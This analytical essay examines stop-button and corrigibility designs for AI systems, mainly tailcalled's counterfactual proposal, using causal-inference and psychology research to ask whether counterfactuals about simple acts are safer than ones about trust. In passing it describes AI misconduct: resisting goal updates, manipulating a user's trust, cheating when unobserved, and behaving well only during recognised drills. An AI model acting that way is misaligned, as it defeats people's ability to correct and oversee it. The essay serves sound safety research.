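Each design so far imagines that the machine's reward, the button or the person is different. Holtman, who has written several papers on shutdown, describes his *counterfactual planning* as maximising utility in a pretend model of the world. The machine plans in that model and acts in the real world. tailcalled reads this as a counterfactual about the physical world, and thinks the button proposal is more likely than Holtman's to make the machine actively help with a shutdown, but also more likely to fail when real situations differ from those in training.

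Holtman's agent stops whenever the button goes down, whether a person pressed it or a rock fell on it, because he didn't trust machine learning to tell these apart in every emergency. tailcalled's proposal relies on a model of what people are trying to do, so it has to make a similar distinction. The benefit is that the machine would press the button for Mira if she were trying to reach it and couldn't.

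Armstrong has also applied a counterfactual to goals written in ordinary language, such as "increase human happiness". The machine would follow whatever meaning a pure learning algorithm would have given those words without interference, so it would gain nothing by corrupting its own understanding of them. But the algorithm would still have to infer what people mean by happiness, and Armstrong concedes that people don't know this themselves outside familiar situations.

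A more recent design needs no model of people's attempts. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) deals with machines that resist updates to their goals. The designers first let the machine reject any update without penalty, so its original goal gives it no reason to avoid updates in more harmful ways. The machine then predicts how well each action would serve that goal if it also rejected the update. Finally, the designers reward it for taking the actions with the best predictions without rejecting any updates. The predictions depend on a hypothetical change to the machine's own action, not on whether Mira would have asked for the update.

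## Why might a counterfactual about a simple act be safer than one about abstract behaviour?

tailcalled gave only one reason for preferring counterfactuals about simple acts, which is that such acts seem more predictable. One other remark in *Stop button* bears on the preference. A footnote considers a further counterfactual in which everybody trusts the machine, so that it would have no reason to manipulate their trust. But trust, tailcalled adds, is "a lot more abstract" than trying to press a button, so a counterfactual about it may be much harder to define.

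Neither remark comes with an argument. The one below is a reconstruction from the rest of the post and from the literature on causation, and tailcalled might not accept every step:

1. To impose a counterfactual, designers need a variable that they can set in the machine's model of the world.
2. A simple act tells them almost exactly what to set, whereas an abstract attitude can take many forms with different effects.
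3. What the machine imagines under an abstract counterfactual therefore depends on which form the designers choose, and they have little means of checking that choice.
4. A machine is less safe if it optimises against imagined consequences that its designers can't foresee.

### Finding something to set

According to *Stop button*, the machine's model must be modular enough for designers to find a variable for someone's wish to press the button and keep resetting that variable while the simulation runs. If the model spreads Mira's wish over thousands of numbers that also represent her hunger and mood, designers can't change the wish without changing those too.

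Designers could try to do without a named variable by filming people who trust their machines, training a model of a person on the films, and substituting it for the ordinary model of Mira. But the choice of films would determine what counts as trust, because some people who trust a machine never check its work, while others check it every day out of habit. The designers would still be replacing one part of the model with another, so they need something to set with or without a named variable.

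Even after choosing the right variable for a counterfactual, one has to decide what else changes with it. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* illustrates this with a trial. A journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a street brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. A juror who sets "took part in the brawl" to false, but still remembers the outburst and the judge's reaction, has to explain why both spoke as though he had taken part. The juror might infer a conspiracy to frame the accused, and therefore that he is innocent, which is not what the judge meant.

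The conspiracy arises only because the juror holds the outburst fixed. For Mira's bad night, we changed one box and followed the arrows forward. By that method, a journalist with no brawl to report would have said nothing. tailcalled's simulations also run forward, but the machine inside a simulation has only its observations. If it sees Mira try to stop it for no apparent reason, it is in much the same position as the juror. Nate Soares argued in the comments on *Stop button* that an intelligent machine would notice this and, having found physics reliable everywhere else, would suspect some strange force around people's brains.

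tailcalled doubted that a neural network would be so troubled by an exception that held throughout its training. They also pointed out that a machine that works correctly shuts down soon after someone tries to stop it, so it has little time to get into unfamiliar situations. That second reply is much better for a button than for trust. Suppose the machine has ruined Mira's dinner every night for a month. If the designers make her try to press the button, the machine has about a minute of surprising behaviour to explain. If they make her trust it, her behaviour becomes surprising again every time she hands over her purse.

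The trial also shows that the effect of an intervention depends on the direction of the causal arrows. The accused may have joined the brawl because he belonged to a gang, or joined the gang by taking part in the brawl. Similarly, Mira may leave her keys with the machine because she trusts it, and may have come to trust it because she left her keys there and nothing went wrong. An intervention on trust cuts the arrows into it, so designers have to know which ones those are. In the button case, they can be sure that the attempt causes the press.

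### Two kinds of cholesterol

The best support for the claim that abstract variables are ambiguous comes from medicine. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines consider researchers who find that high cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two, so any diet that changes the total does so by changing one or both.

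Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's risk of heart disease in per cent is

10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL.

A total cholesterol of 200 gives a risk of 20 per cent if it consists of 150 LDL and 50 HDL, but only 10 per cent if it consists of 100 of each. "Set total cholesterol to 200" therefore has no definite effect on the risk unless we specify the split between LDL and HDL. If both kinds were equally harmful, and the formula had a plus sign in place of the minus, a total of 200 would give a risk of 30 per cent however it was split, and we could predict the effect without distinguishing the two kinds.

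Spirtes and Scheines use a hypothetical example in which HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. People with a medium total have a 10 per cent chance of heart disease if HDL is the high one and an 80 per cent chance if LDL is. About 48 per cent of the whole population in the example has heart disease, so telling people to reach a medium total could prevent many cases or cause many more, depending on which one is high. Past data wouldn't reveal this danger, because about 61 per cent of people who already have a medium total have heart disease, and that figure is wrong for both combinations.

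When someone asks for the effect of a medium total, Spirtes and Scheines would accept as an answer the whole range of effects, an average weighted by how likely each way of reaching the total is, or "can't tell". They call it misleading to give one of the possible numbers without mentioning the others. A randomised trial would do this, because its results would not show how much they depended on the particular drug or diet.

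Trust may be a total of this kind. Mira might trust the machine to buy good food, and so stop reading the receipts, or she might trust it to stop when she tells it to, and read them as often as before. The instruction "Mira trusts the machine" fits both cases, but the machine's best choice can differ between them. Suppose it can replace good cake with cheap cake, gaining 0.05 if she doesn't read the receipt and losing 0.20 if she does. If she never reads receipts, each swap is worth 0.05 and the machine should always make it. If she reads half of them, each swap is worth an average of ½ × 0.05 − ½ × 0.20 = −0.075, and the machine should never make it.

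### The quarrel about obesity

Epidemiologists have argued for years about whether such variables have effects at all. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) quotes a paper by Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman about body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. They objected that studies of obesity and death don't specify which interventions on the index they are comparing. Two ways of bringing the same person to the same index might lead to different risks of death. They concluded that these studies violate *consistency*, which roughly requires that a treatment would have the same result for a patient however he came to take it. *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) examines how this condition bears on practical decisions.

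Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of interventions, thinks this confuses a cause with the tools for changing it. For him, setting obesity means making the smallest hypothetical change that would produce it and leaving everything else alone. He imagines Lady Nature adding 1 per cent to the fat in a certain muscle, without any diet or exercise. He compares obesity to smoking. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising much more easily than they can stop people smoking, but scientists still want to know what smoking itself does, because that knowledge carries over to other countries and policies.

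Other critics objected to the requirement that people be able to carry out the intervention. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, point out that scientists regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before they had statins to lower it. This dispute hardly affects tailcalled's proposal, because designers intervene in a simulation, where they can change things that no doctor could, but they still have to know what to change. Vandenbroucke and colleagues also quote the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, whose point applies to simulations as much as to hospitals. He writes that it is easier to imagine the rest of the universe staying the same if a patient had taken a different pill than if yesterday's temperature had been ten degrees lower.

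Pearl's defence of counterfactuals about obesity assumes that researchers can list the bodily factors that make up obesity and model their joint effect. A similar list would make the cholesterol example unambiguous too, because researchers would set LDL and HDL separately. Nobody has a comparable list for trust, so the defence doesn't extend to it. Pearl concedes that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" leads to a range of results, and "make Mira trust the machine in one way or another" is the same sort of instruction.

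But his other examples show that abstractness alone doesn't make a counterfactual less safe. The pressure in a tyre summarises the collisions of countless molecules, and a driver can raise it by adding air or heating the air already there. The bumpiness of the ride depends on the pressure, whichever way the driver raised it.

Spirtes and Scheines count a summary as sound if every way of producing a given value has the same effect on the outcome. In a second version of their example, a medium total cholesterol gives a 30 per cent chance of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. The total is then a good variable for studying heart disease, but a bad one for studying another disease that depends on HDL alone, whose probability at a medium total is still either 20 or 90 per cent, depending on which kind is high. For this reason, *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*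 describes the requirement for well-defined interventions as relative to a particular effect. Trust might likewise be a sound summary for predicting whether Mira keeps the machine, but not for predicting whether she reads its receipts.

The second version of the example also depends on the two routes to a medium total happening to have exactly the same effect. A standard assumption in causal inference excludes such coincidences, so Spirtes and Scheines have to weaken it. For pressure, physics explains why the routes agree, but nobody has a similar reason to expect different kinds of trust to have equal effects.

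### How ambiguous is a simple act?

Simple acts can also be done in different ways. According to VanderWeele (2018), ambiguity can arise whenever someone fails to specify enough of the state of the universe for the outcome, and "Mira tries to press the button" leaves out the wet floor. In the earlier example, the designers assume that she walks calmly on three quarters of her attempts, succeeding in 98 per cent of those, and runs in with muddy hands on the rest, succeeding in 86 per cent. If she really walks on only half of them, her success rate is 92 per cent rather than 95, an error of 3 percentage points. In the example where people reach a medium total by two routes, with risks of 10 and 80 per cent, the same mistake in the weights would produce an error of 17.5 points. With two forms, the error equals the mistake in the weights multiplied by the gap between the effects. Because that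 gap is only 12 points for the button, designers can predict Mira's success rate fairly well even if they know very little about how she would go about pressing it.

The gap is small because engineers built the button to respond to pressure and nothing else, so Mira's mood, her reasons and the state of her hands make hardly any difference once she presses it. A raised eyebrow is just as short and observable as a press, but its effect depends on who sees it and how they interpret it. Signing a mortgage takes a few seconds and may affect the signer for thirty years. tailcalled's preference therefore makes most sense for simple acts that operate a mechanism with one dependable response, and many simple acts don't operate one.

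### What "predictable" means here

"Predictable" could refer to P(A), the probability that a person will do A, or to P(Y | do(A)), the probability that Y will follow if someone intervenes to set A. tailcalled doesn't say which they meant.

Predicting whether someone will do something can be much easier or harder than predicting what would follow if they did. Suppose Mira tries to press the button about once a year, for reasons that range from a burning smell to a quarrel with her brother. We can't predict which evening she will try, but if she does, she will probably succeed. Now suppose that she has trusted the machine for five years and almost certainly will tomorrow. Her trust is easy to predict, but that doesn't tell us what would follow if the designers imposed trust on a simulated Mira who had just found the cheap cake.

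For the button proposal, the effect of the act matters much more than its probability, because B_s assumes an attempt. The case for simple counterfactuals could therefore hold even if psychologists can't forecast single acts better than attitudes.

Designers need to forecast how she would try, so that the machine can recognise a real attempt, but they don't need to forecast her reasons. Her reasons matter more when the counterfactual is about trust, because they largely determine what she will do next.

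### Checking by drill

A designer can check a prediction about the button by asking people to press it. Suppose the engineers choose a hundred evenings at random and ask Mira to go and stop the machine on each one. If she succeeds on 95 of them, her true success rate is probably between 89% and 98%. The drill is also an intervention in the strict sense, since the engineers' random choice, rather than her usual reasons, determines when she tries. It therefore estimates the same quantity that the machine's model has to get right.

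Nobody can run the same drill for trust. If the engineers ask Mira to trust the machine this evening, she can only act as if she trusts it, for example by not reading the receipt. The engineers will then have chosen one form of trust for her. They could measure her trust with a questionnaire or by how much money she leaves with the machine, but each measure may favour a different form of trust.

A theory of Mira's values is harder to test than a prediction about what she will do. If a model predicts that she will eat cake tonight and she doesn't, its designers learn that night that it was wrong. If it classifies eating the cake as a mistake by her own values, nothing she does tonight can refute that claim. Designers can therefore discover errors about short-term behaviour early and with little effort, while errors about values can persist through any number of successful predictions.

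Designers might still be able to check an abstract counterfactual by adapting a test from research on weight loss. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal that researchers randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If all the treatments improved health by about the same amount, the researchers could reasonably attribute the improvement to the weight loss itself. Designers could likewise simulate several kinds of trust and find the machine's best policy under each. If the policies are the same, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. If the machine swaps the cakes under one policy but not another, the designers know that "trust" is too vague. The test covers only the kinds of trust that the designers think of, and it assumes that their model of each kind is accurate.

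Drills have limits too. Someone asked to press a button in a drill is calmer than someone who has just seen the machine do something terrible. A capable machine might also recognise the drill and behave well until it ends.

### Why foresight matters

Designers might hope to deal with ambiguity by averaging over several kinds of trust, as researchers can average over ways of reaching a medium total. In the cake example, let w be the weight they give to a Mira who never reads receipts, with the rest going to one who reads half. The average value of a swap is

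0.05w − 0.075(1 − w),

which is positive whenever w is greater than 0.6. If the designers choose 0.7, the machine will swap the cakes every time, although the real Mira may read half her receipts and mind very much. With a weight of 0.5 it would never do so. Someone who merely described how Mira behaves could shift the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 without much consequence. A machine that searches for the best policy turns the same shift into a complete change of conduct, and it will do this wherever an error in the imagined person makes a bad policy look good.

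Unforeseen behaviour is dangerous when the score leaves out something people care about and the machine finds a policy that sacrifices it. A chess program's designers are delighted by moves they would never have thought of, because they only want it to win. If designers can foresee the effects of a counterfactual, they have a chance to notice a dangerous policy before anyone runs it.

A simple act lets the designers foresee only the outcomes near the act. In one scenario in *Stop button*, people press the button and the machine stops, but drones it built earlier carry on and eventually kill everyone. tailcalled rates both terms of the formula as high in this case. The designers would have correctly predicted the button's effect on the machine but missed the drones. At most, then, the argument shows that a simple counterfactual removes one source of error from a design that may contain others.

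### Trying and wanting

The reconstruction treats the button press as an observable act, but *Stop button* doesn't do so consistently. It first defines the counterfactual by whether a person "tries to press" the button, then requires a variable that represents whether the person wants to press it, which is a state of mind. The commenter who doubted that "wants to press the button" was easier to specify than other wants had therefore found a weak point. If designers must find a want inside the model of Mira, they seem to face the same problem that simple acts were supposed to avoid.

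The counterfactual could be about physically pressing the button instead of wanting to press it. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a machine that ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off when it sees someone press it. This machine doesn't need a theory of wanting, but it also doesn't make any serious effort to press the button or any effort to avoid pressing it. If someone leaves the button on the floor, the machine may stand on it. tailcalled wanted a machine that would help Mira if she couldn't reach the button, and such a machine has to infer what she is trying to do.

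A counterfactual about pressing a button may be safer because wanting to press one is an unusually shallow want. tailcalled commented that a person who wants to press the button, and can, will presumably just do so. As long as the button is within reach, designers can treat the want as whatever produces the movement and ignore the rest of her mind. Their simulation needs only a model of a person who goes to the button. No single movement would reveal trust in the same way.

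This answer works less well when the button is out of reach, because what people do may then not match what they want. Mira may want to stop the machine but be too frightened to move, or she may reach for the salt beside the button. In another scenario in *Stop button*, aliens who can't get to the button alter people's brains until they want to press it, and the machine presses it for them. tailcalled again rates both terms as high. The post acknowledges that a machine that looks for the desire behind the act would also have a reason to watch people closely for signs of it.

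The objection therefore shows that even the simplest useful counterfactual involves some psychology, and that it involves more when designers want more help from the machine. But the button is still an easier case than trust, because most people could agree on whether Mira was going for the button even if they disagreed completely about why.

### From a button to fairness

Whether a counterfactual is safe to use depends less on how abstract its wording sounds than on how differently its forms would turn out. Five cases show the difficulty increasing:

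| What designers would set | Forms that might matter | Can people do it on request? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | Calm or hurried | Yes |
| Naming a dish | Exact or vague | Yes |
| Approving a plan | With or without understanding it | They can say yes, but not understand at will |
| Trusting a system | In its skill, its honesty or its willingness to stop | They can only act as if they did |
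| Valuing fairness | Equal shares, shares by need or shares by effort | They can only act as if they did |

Naming a dish conveys more information than pressing a button, and *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* explains that tailcalled wanted people to have richer controls than a choice between stopping and continuing. A dish's name is also slightly more ambiguous than a button press. If Mira says "curry", she may get a mild one or one that she can't eat. But she will know at the first mouthful, and the designers can fix the problem with a longer menu.

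Approving a plan can mean just saying yes to it, or it can mean agreeing to it with understanding. Suppose the machine will carry out its plan for the month's shopping if Mira says yes and drop it if she says no. The designers can make a simulated Mira say either word as easily as they can make her press a button. But if the plan is forty pages long, she may say yes without having read every clause. To make her approve with understanding, the designers would have to decide what she understands. She might know the cost of every item but miss that together the items break the diet her doctor prescribed.

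Designers can make trust more definite by replacing it with one of its signs, such as "leaves the front-door key with the machine". That sign would belong near the top of the table, but the machine would then be free to manipulate every other kind of trust. The aim in the footnote was to remove any reason to manipulate trust, so the counterfactual would have to cover trust as a whole.

Fairness raises a further difficulty because people use the word for rival moral views. Suppose twelve slices of cake are to go to three people, one of whom baked it and one of whom hasn't eaten all day. Someone who puts equality first would give each person four slices, someone who puts need first would give more to the hungry person, and someone who puts effort first would give more to the baker. All three might say that they value fairness. A psychologist could at least find out which kind of trust Mira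 has in her machine by watching what she checks. But designers who set "values fairness" to yes would have to decide which of the three views counts as fairness, and they couldn't settle that by watching people divide cake.

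## Are single acts in fact easier to predict than attitudes and traits?

A psychologist who has watched someone divide cake fifty times can predict fairly well how that person usually divides it, but much less well how they will divide the next one. If tailcalled's remark that simple acts seem more predictable is about forecasting what people will do, much of the psychological evidence contradicts it.

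### Averages over many acts

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people behave much less consistently than theories of personality implied. Researchers usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between two acts that should have shown the same trait. (A correlation of 0 would mean that one act was no help in predicting the other, and 1 that it predicted the other perfectly.) By these figures, someone who returns a lost wallet is only slightly more likely than other people to own up to breaking a window.

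Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been measuring too little behaviour. He had students record their feelings and actions every day for several weeks, then compared their odd-numbered days with their even-numbered ones. Correlations between single days were mostly below 0.3, but they often rose to around 0.9 as he averaged over more days. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, he found this across several kinds of response, and Jaccard had already shown in 1974 that such averages are much easier to predict than single responses.

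A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 explains the improvement. Suppose that one act correlates 0.15 with another of its kind. A lasting tendency then accounts for 15 per cent of the variance between people in any one act, and passing influences, such as mood or company, account for the other 85 per cent. Now add up k acts. The tendency pushes them all in the same direction, so its contribution to the variance grows with k². The passing influences partly cancel, so theirs grows only with k. The tendency's share of the variance in the total is therefore

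0.15k² / (0.15k² + 0.85k) = 0.15k / [1 + 0.15(k − 1)].

For 20 acts this is 3/3.85, or 0.78. Psychologists call it the *reliability* of the total. It is also the expected correlation between this total and the total of 20 more acts of the same kind.

A longer record is much less help in predicting the next single act. The correlation between a total and one further act is the square root of 0.15 times the total's reliability:

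| Acts recorded | Correlation with an equally long new record | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The values in the last column cannot exceed √0.15, or about 0.39, however long the record is, because the temporary influences on the next act have not happened yet.

The same thing happens with one person's habits. If Mira has an 80 per cent chance of eating cake each evening, independently of the other evenings, an observer who always forecasts cake will be wrong about one evening in five. Over 100 evenings, the observer can predict that she will eat cake on about 80, and will seldom be off by more than 8.

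Averaging one kind of behaviour over many occasions may not help to predict another kind. Mischel and Philip Peake answered Epstein in 1982 with a study of conscientiousness among American college students, including their punctuality and neatness. After averaging over occasions, they found that the same kind of behaviour at different times correlated 0.65 on average, but different kinds of conscientious behaviour correlated only 0.13. A long record of how often Mira leaves the cake may therefore be a good guide to how often she will leave it next month, but a poor guide to whether she will see a doctor. To predict whether she "cares about her health", an observer needs a record of many kinds of healthy behaviour.

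### Acts that nearly everyone performs

These correlations measure how well one act distinguishes between people, not how often a forecast is right. Suppose an engineer asks 100 people to press a button and 98 do. A forecast that all 100 will press it is wrong only twice. Yet a personality test would probably correlate very weakly with pressing, because people hardly differ in whether they press. Psychologists mostly study acts on which people differ, so their results don't show that all single acts are hard to forecast.

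This partly supports tailcalled's premise. When the situation gives almost everyone the same strong reason to do something simple, an observer can predict that they'll do it without knowing much about them. But Mira's unprompted attempts to stop the machine aren't like this. If she makes one attempt a year, predicting every evening that she won't try will be right 364 times out of 365 but will miss the only attempt.

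### Attitudes that match the act

Psychologists have also asked whether people's attitudes predict what they do. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and nearly every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. He then wrote to ask each one whether it would accept Chinese guests, and almost all that replied said no. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) recount this study and the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple.

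Stephen Corey's 1937 study avoided that problem. He measured students' attitudes to cheating, let them mark their own tests, and found almost no relation between their attitudes and how much they cheated. By the late 1960s psychologists had published at least 45 studies comparing attitudes with observed behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed this research in 1969 and concluded that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". He doubted that people had stable attitudes.

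Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen thought that researchers had been comparing general attitudes with specific acts. In 1974 they measured people's attitudes to religion and asked which of 100 religious activities they took part in. The attitudes usually predicted any single activity poorly, but their correlations with a total across all 100 were between 0.61 and 0.71. One believer may give money to a church and another may organise its picnic, so neither act alone is a good measure of either believer's attitude to the church.

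The same reasoning suggests that predicting a specific act requires knowing a specific attitude. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and acts by their target, action, context and time. They concluded from earlier studies that attitudes predict behaviour strongly only if at least the target and the action match. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether people will enrol in an evening course should ask how they feel about enrolling in it, not about education.

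The best evidence comes from studies that varied how closely the attitude matched the act and kept everything else the same. Kraus's *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* combined the results of 88 studies, eight of which made this comparison directly. In those eight, Ajzen and colleagues report, attitudes towards the act itself correlated 0.54 with the act, while general attitudes correlated 0.13. The specific attitudes therefore account for about 29 per cent of the variance in what people did, and the general ones for less than 2 per cent.

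Some of the strong correlations may be inflated. Kraus found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behaviour, and people who want to seem consistent may describe their conduct to fit the attitudes they have just expressed. The 100 religious activities were also self-reported. Corey, by contrast, compared the marks that students gave themselves with the correct ones.

Attitudes also predict acts better when people have more at stake. In a 1982 study, students gave their views on a proposed exam that they might have to pass to graduate, then had chances to act on those views, such as by signing a petition. Attitudes correlated with single acts at 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students with the least at stake, and at 0.60 to 0.74 among the third with the most. People have a lot at stake when a machine becomes dangerous, so their attempts to stop it may be easier to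 predict than the results for low-stakes matters suggest.

This research implies that asking Mira how much she trusts the machine is a poor way to predict whether she will press the button tonight, though a good way to predict how she will treat the machine over a year. To predict the press, designers would do better to ask how she would feel about pressing the button tonight if dinner were burning. Her answer would still be a report on her state of mind, so predicting even the simplest act well may depend on psychology.

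### How well computers forecast individuals

A well-known test cast doubt on whether larger data sets and better methods would make single acts easier to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the children's lives from birth to age nine. The organisers checked the predictions against results that the teams had not seen.

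The best predictions explained about 20 per cent of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables, including the mother's education and the same outcome at an earlier age. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and argued that such outcomes will often stay hard to predict, even with large data sets and complex algorithms. An eviction depends on a landlord as well as a tenant, and may result from an illness that nobody could have foreseen when the child was nine.

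Choices in a laboratory are easier to forecast because the experimenter fixes the options and only minutes pass between choices. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model from Meta that they had trained further on written records of 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. When tested on participants whose records it had not seen, Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64 per cent (geometric mean) to the choice each person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for the models psychologists had designed for the particular experiments.

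Before each prediction, Centaur received the person's real choices up to that point, an advantage that a simulation would lack. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues reported in 2025 that when Centaur has to produce a whole series of choices by itself, as an imaginary participant, its behaviour departs systematically from that of real people. A small error in one choice changes the situation in which it makes the next, and there are no real choices to correct it.

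In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate 1,052 individual Americans. An AI interviewer questioned each person for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer as that person. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched the person's own answers 69 per cent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81 per cent of the time, so the simulations did 85 per cent as well as the people themselves. Simulations given only facts such as age, sex and race reached 71 per cent on the same scale. In economic games, where people had to share or risk money, the simulations based on interviews were not clearly better.

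A larger set of tests produced a weaker result. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built such *digital twins* from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. They ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, and compared 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2. The detailed personal data helped the twins reproduce differences between people, but did little to improve their predictions of anyone's exact answers. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

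The results of 85 per cent and 0.2 are less contradictory than they look. If nine people in ten agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees is right nine times in ten but can't identify the person who disagrees. The two projects also used different questions. Better language models may improve on both results, but even a perfect one could not have matched all of Park's participants on both occasions, because they often changed their answers.

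### From one environment to another

Forecasts usually assume the future will resemble the past, but designers may need to know what happens after they change something. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer with unlimited data about an old environment could deduce about an agent's choices in a new one. They have AI systems in mind, and begin with one that always takes the action it expects to score best. The observer can see the system's circumstances, actions and scores, but not the causal model of the world it uses to choose. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the results of its actions in the old environment.

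In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Suppose that 40 per cent of its patients have a certain blood pressure, and that A works for all of these patients and B for half. Doctors then introduce a drug that gives every patient that blood pressure. Nobody can deduce from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will now choose, although A may seem the obvious choice. The AI has only seen that blood pressure in patients who had it naturally, so its model could predict any response from the other 60 per cent once the drug has changed theirs. Under that model, A might work for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and B for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the AI could choose either treatment.

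Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out an action exactly when the lowest possible value of some other action is above the highest possible value of this one. Suppose a fraction p of patients already had the blood pressure in question, with the same success rates as before. The lowest possible value for A is p, and the highest for B is p/2 + (1 − p), or 1 − p/2. The first exceeds the second only when p is greater than two thirds, so the observer can predict the AI's choice from the record only if that blood pressure was already common.

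Observing the agent in more environments narrows these ranges. If the agent knows only that something about its patients will change, the ranges become as wide as possible and the observer can't rule anything out.

The result gives designers another reason to run drills with the stop button. If Mira tries to stop the machine once a year, the probability p that she tries on a given evening is about 1/365, and a record of ordinary evenings gives almost no evidence of what the machine predicts will happen when she tries. Random drills add many such attempts to the record.

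Applying the result to people requires weaker assumptions. If the agent overlooks any advantage smaller than 0.2, the observer can rule out treatment B only when p is above 0.8. The observer also has to see the agent's scores, which is a harder problem. Bellot and colleagues note that if the agent is pursuing some other goal, and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the recorded score, the observer can't deduce the agent's choices in the new environment at all. Nobody records scores for Mira's evenings, so an observer would first need assumptions about what she values.

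They also consider whether an agent believes that its decisions are fair. They call a decision fair to someone if it would have had the same value had that person belonged to another group, such as another sex. If the average value for the first group is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent may believe that switching groups would change that average by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero, so behaviour can't prove that the agent believes it is being unfair. The range is also always one unit wide, so behaviour can't show that the agent believes its decisions are even nearly fair. An observer might perfectly predict how the agent will divide cake in familiar circumstances and still not know whether it considers the division fair.

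### Simulating the person who acts

Low correlations between single acts don't count against tailcalled's proposal, because its formula assumes an attempt. But if tailcalled meant "easy to forecast" by "predictable", they do undermine the reason tailcalled gave for the proposal.

The findings still matter for everything the designers leave to the simulation, including how Mira would go to the button and what she would do if the first press failed. The digital twins varied less than real people, so the simulated Mira's behaviour would probably vary too little as well. With a button, that error would be small. For example, if the simulated Mira always walked calmly to the button and never ran in from the garden, training would give the machine no reason to make the button easier to press with muddy hands.

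Longer simulations are more likely to go wrong, as they did for Centaur. Suppose a simulated person has a 95 per cent chance at each step of doing what the real person would have done, and any mistake puts the rest of the simulation off course. The simulation has an 86 per cent chance of still being on course after three steps, which might be enough to reach the button, but a 21 per cent chance after 30 steps, which would cover a few days of trusting the machine with the shopping.

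This comparison is somewhat unfair to abstract behaviour, because designers may not need every step to be right. Given Epstein's result, a simulation could be wrong about which receipts Mira reads and still be right about how many she reads in a month. If the machine commits in advance to swapping good cake for cheap cake on randomly chosen evenings, the designers can calculate how often she will catch it from that number alone. But if the machine can choose the evenings, it will swap the cakes when she is too tired to check, and the designers will also need to know which evenings those are.

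## What is lost when the counterfactual is kept to simple acts?

A simulated Mira is more likely to match the real one for the minute it takes to press a button than for a month of shopping, so designers have good reason to keep the imposed act short. But a short act gives the machine very little information. A button carries one *bit*, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Mira can use it to stop the machine from baking a cake, but not to ask for soup.

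If the machine knows 32 recipes, five yes-or-no signals can identify any one of them, because 2⁵ = 32. With only a stop button, Mira would have to let it start on one dish after another and stop it whenever it chose the wrong one. If it chose the order at random, she would reject 15.5 dishes on average before it reached the right one.

### Ordering food for a meetup

tailcalled examined what richer controls would require in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*. (A *corrigible* system lets people correct it or shut it down.) The machine that orders food trains on simulated people who simply ask for a dish, but real guests also respond to its suggestions. The machine suggests something, a guest explains that she finds it ethically objectionable, and the machine has to suggest something else.

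Suppose four guests each say whether they would eat each of five dishes. These 20 yes-or-no signals have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and each is a separate counterfactual about what people want. At one simulation a second, the designers could run them all in 12 days, but with 40 signals it would take about 35,000 years.

The number of combinations alone might not matter, because designers can train a machine on a sample and hope that it generalises. The bigger problem is that most of the combinations don't resemble real behaviour. A vegetarian who refuses beef will refuse ham too, but if her answers were chosen at random, she would often refuse one and eat the other.

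The timing of the objections is just as unrealistic. Suppose that in the simulations, one objection in ten happens to come straight after the machine suggests the dish in question. Five objections in a row will then do so in only one simulation in 100,000, although this is normal at a real meeting. The machine's average score in training would therefore hardly depend on how it behaves in an ordinary conversation. tailcalled concluded that whatever happens in reality should not be extremely unlikely in training.

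tailcalled credits the underlying objection to Nate Soares. It concerns *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. In training, people's wishes never respond to the machine, because the designers fix them. In use, they do respond. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use, and the evidence is weakest about how the machine treats people's wishes, which is what the designers most wanted to control.

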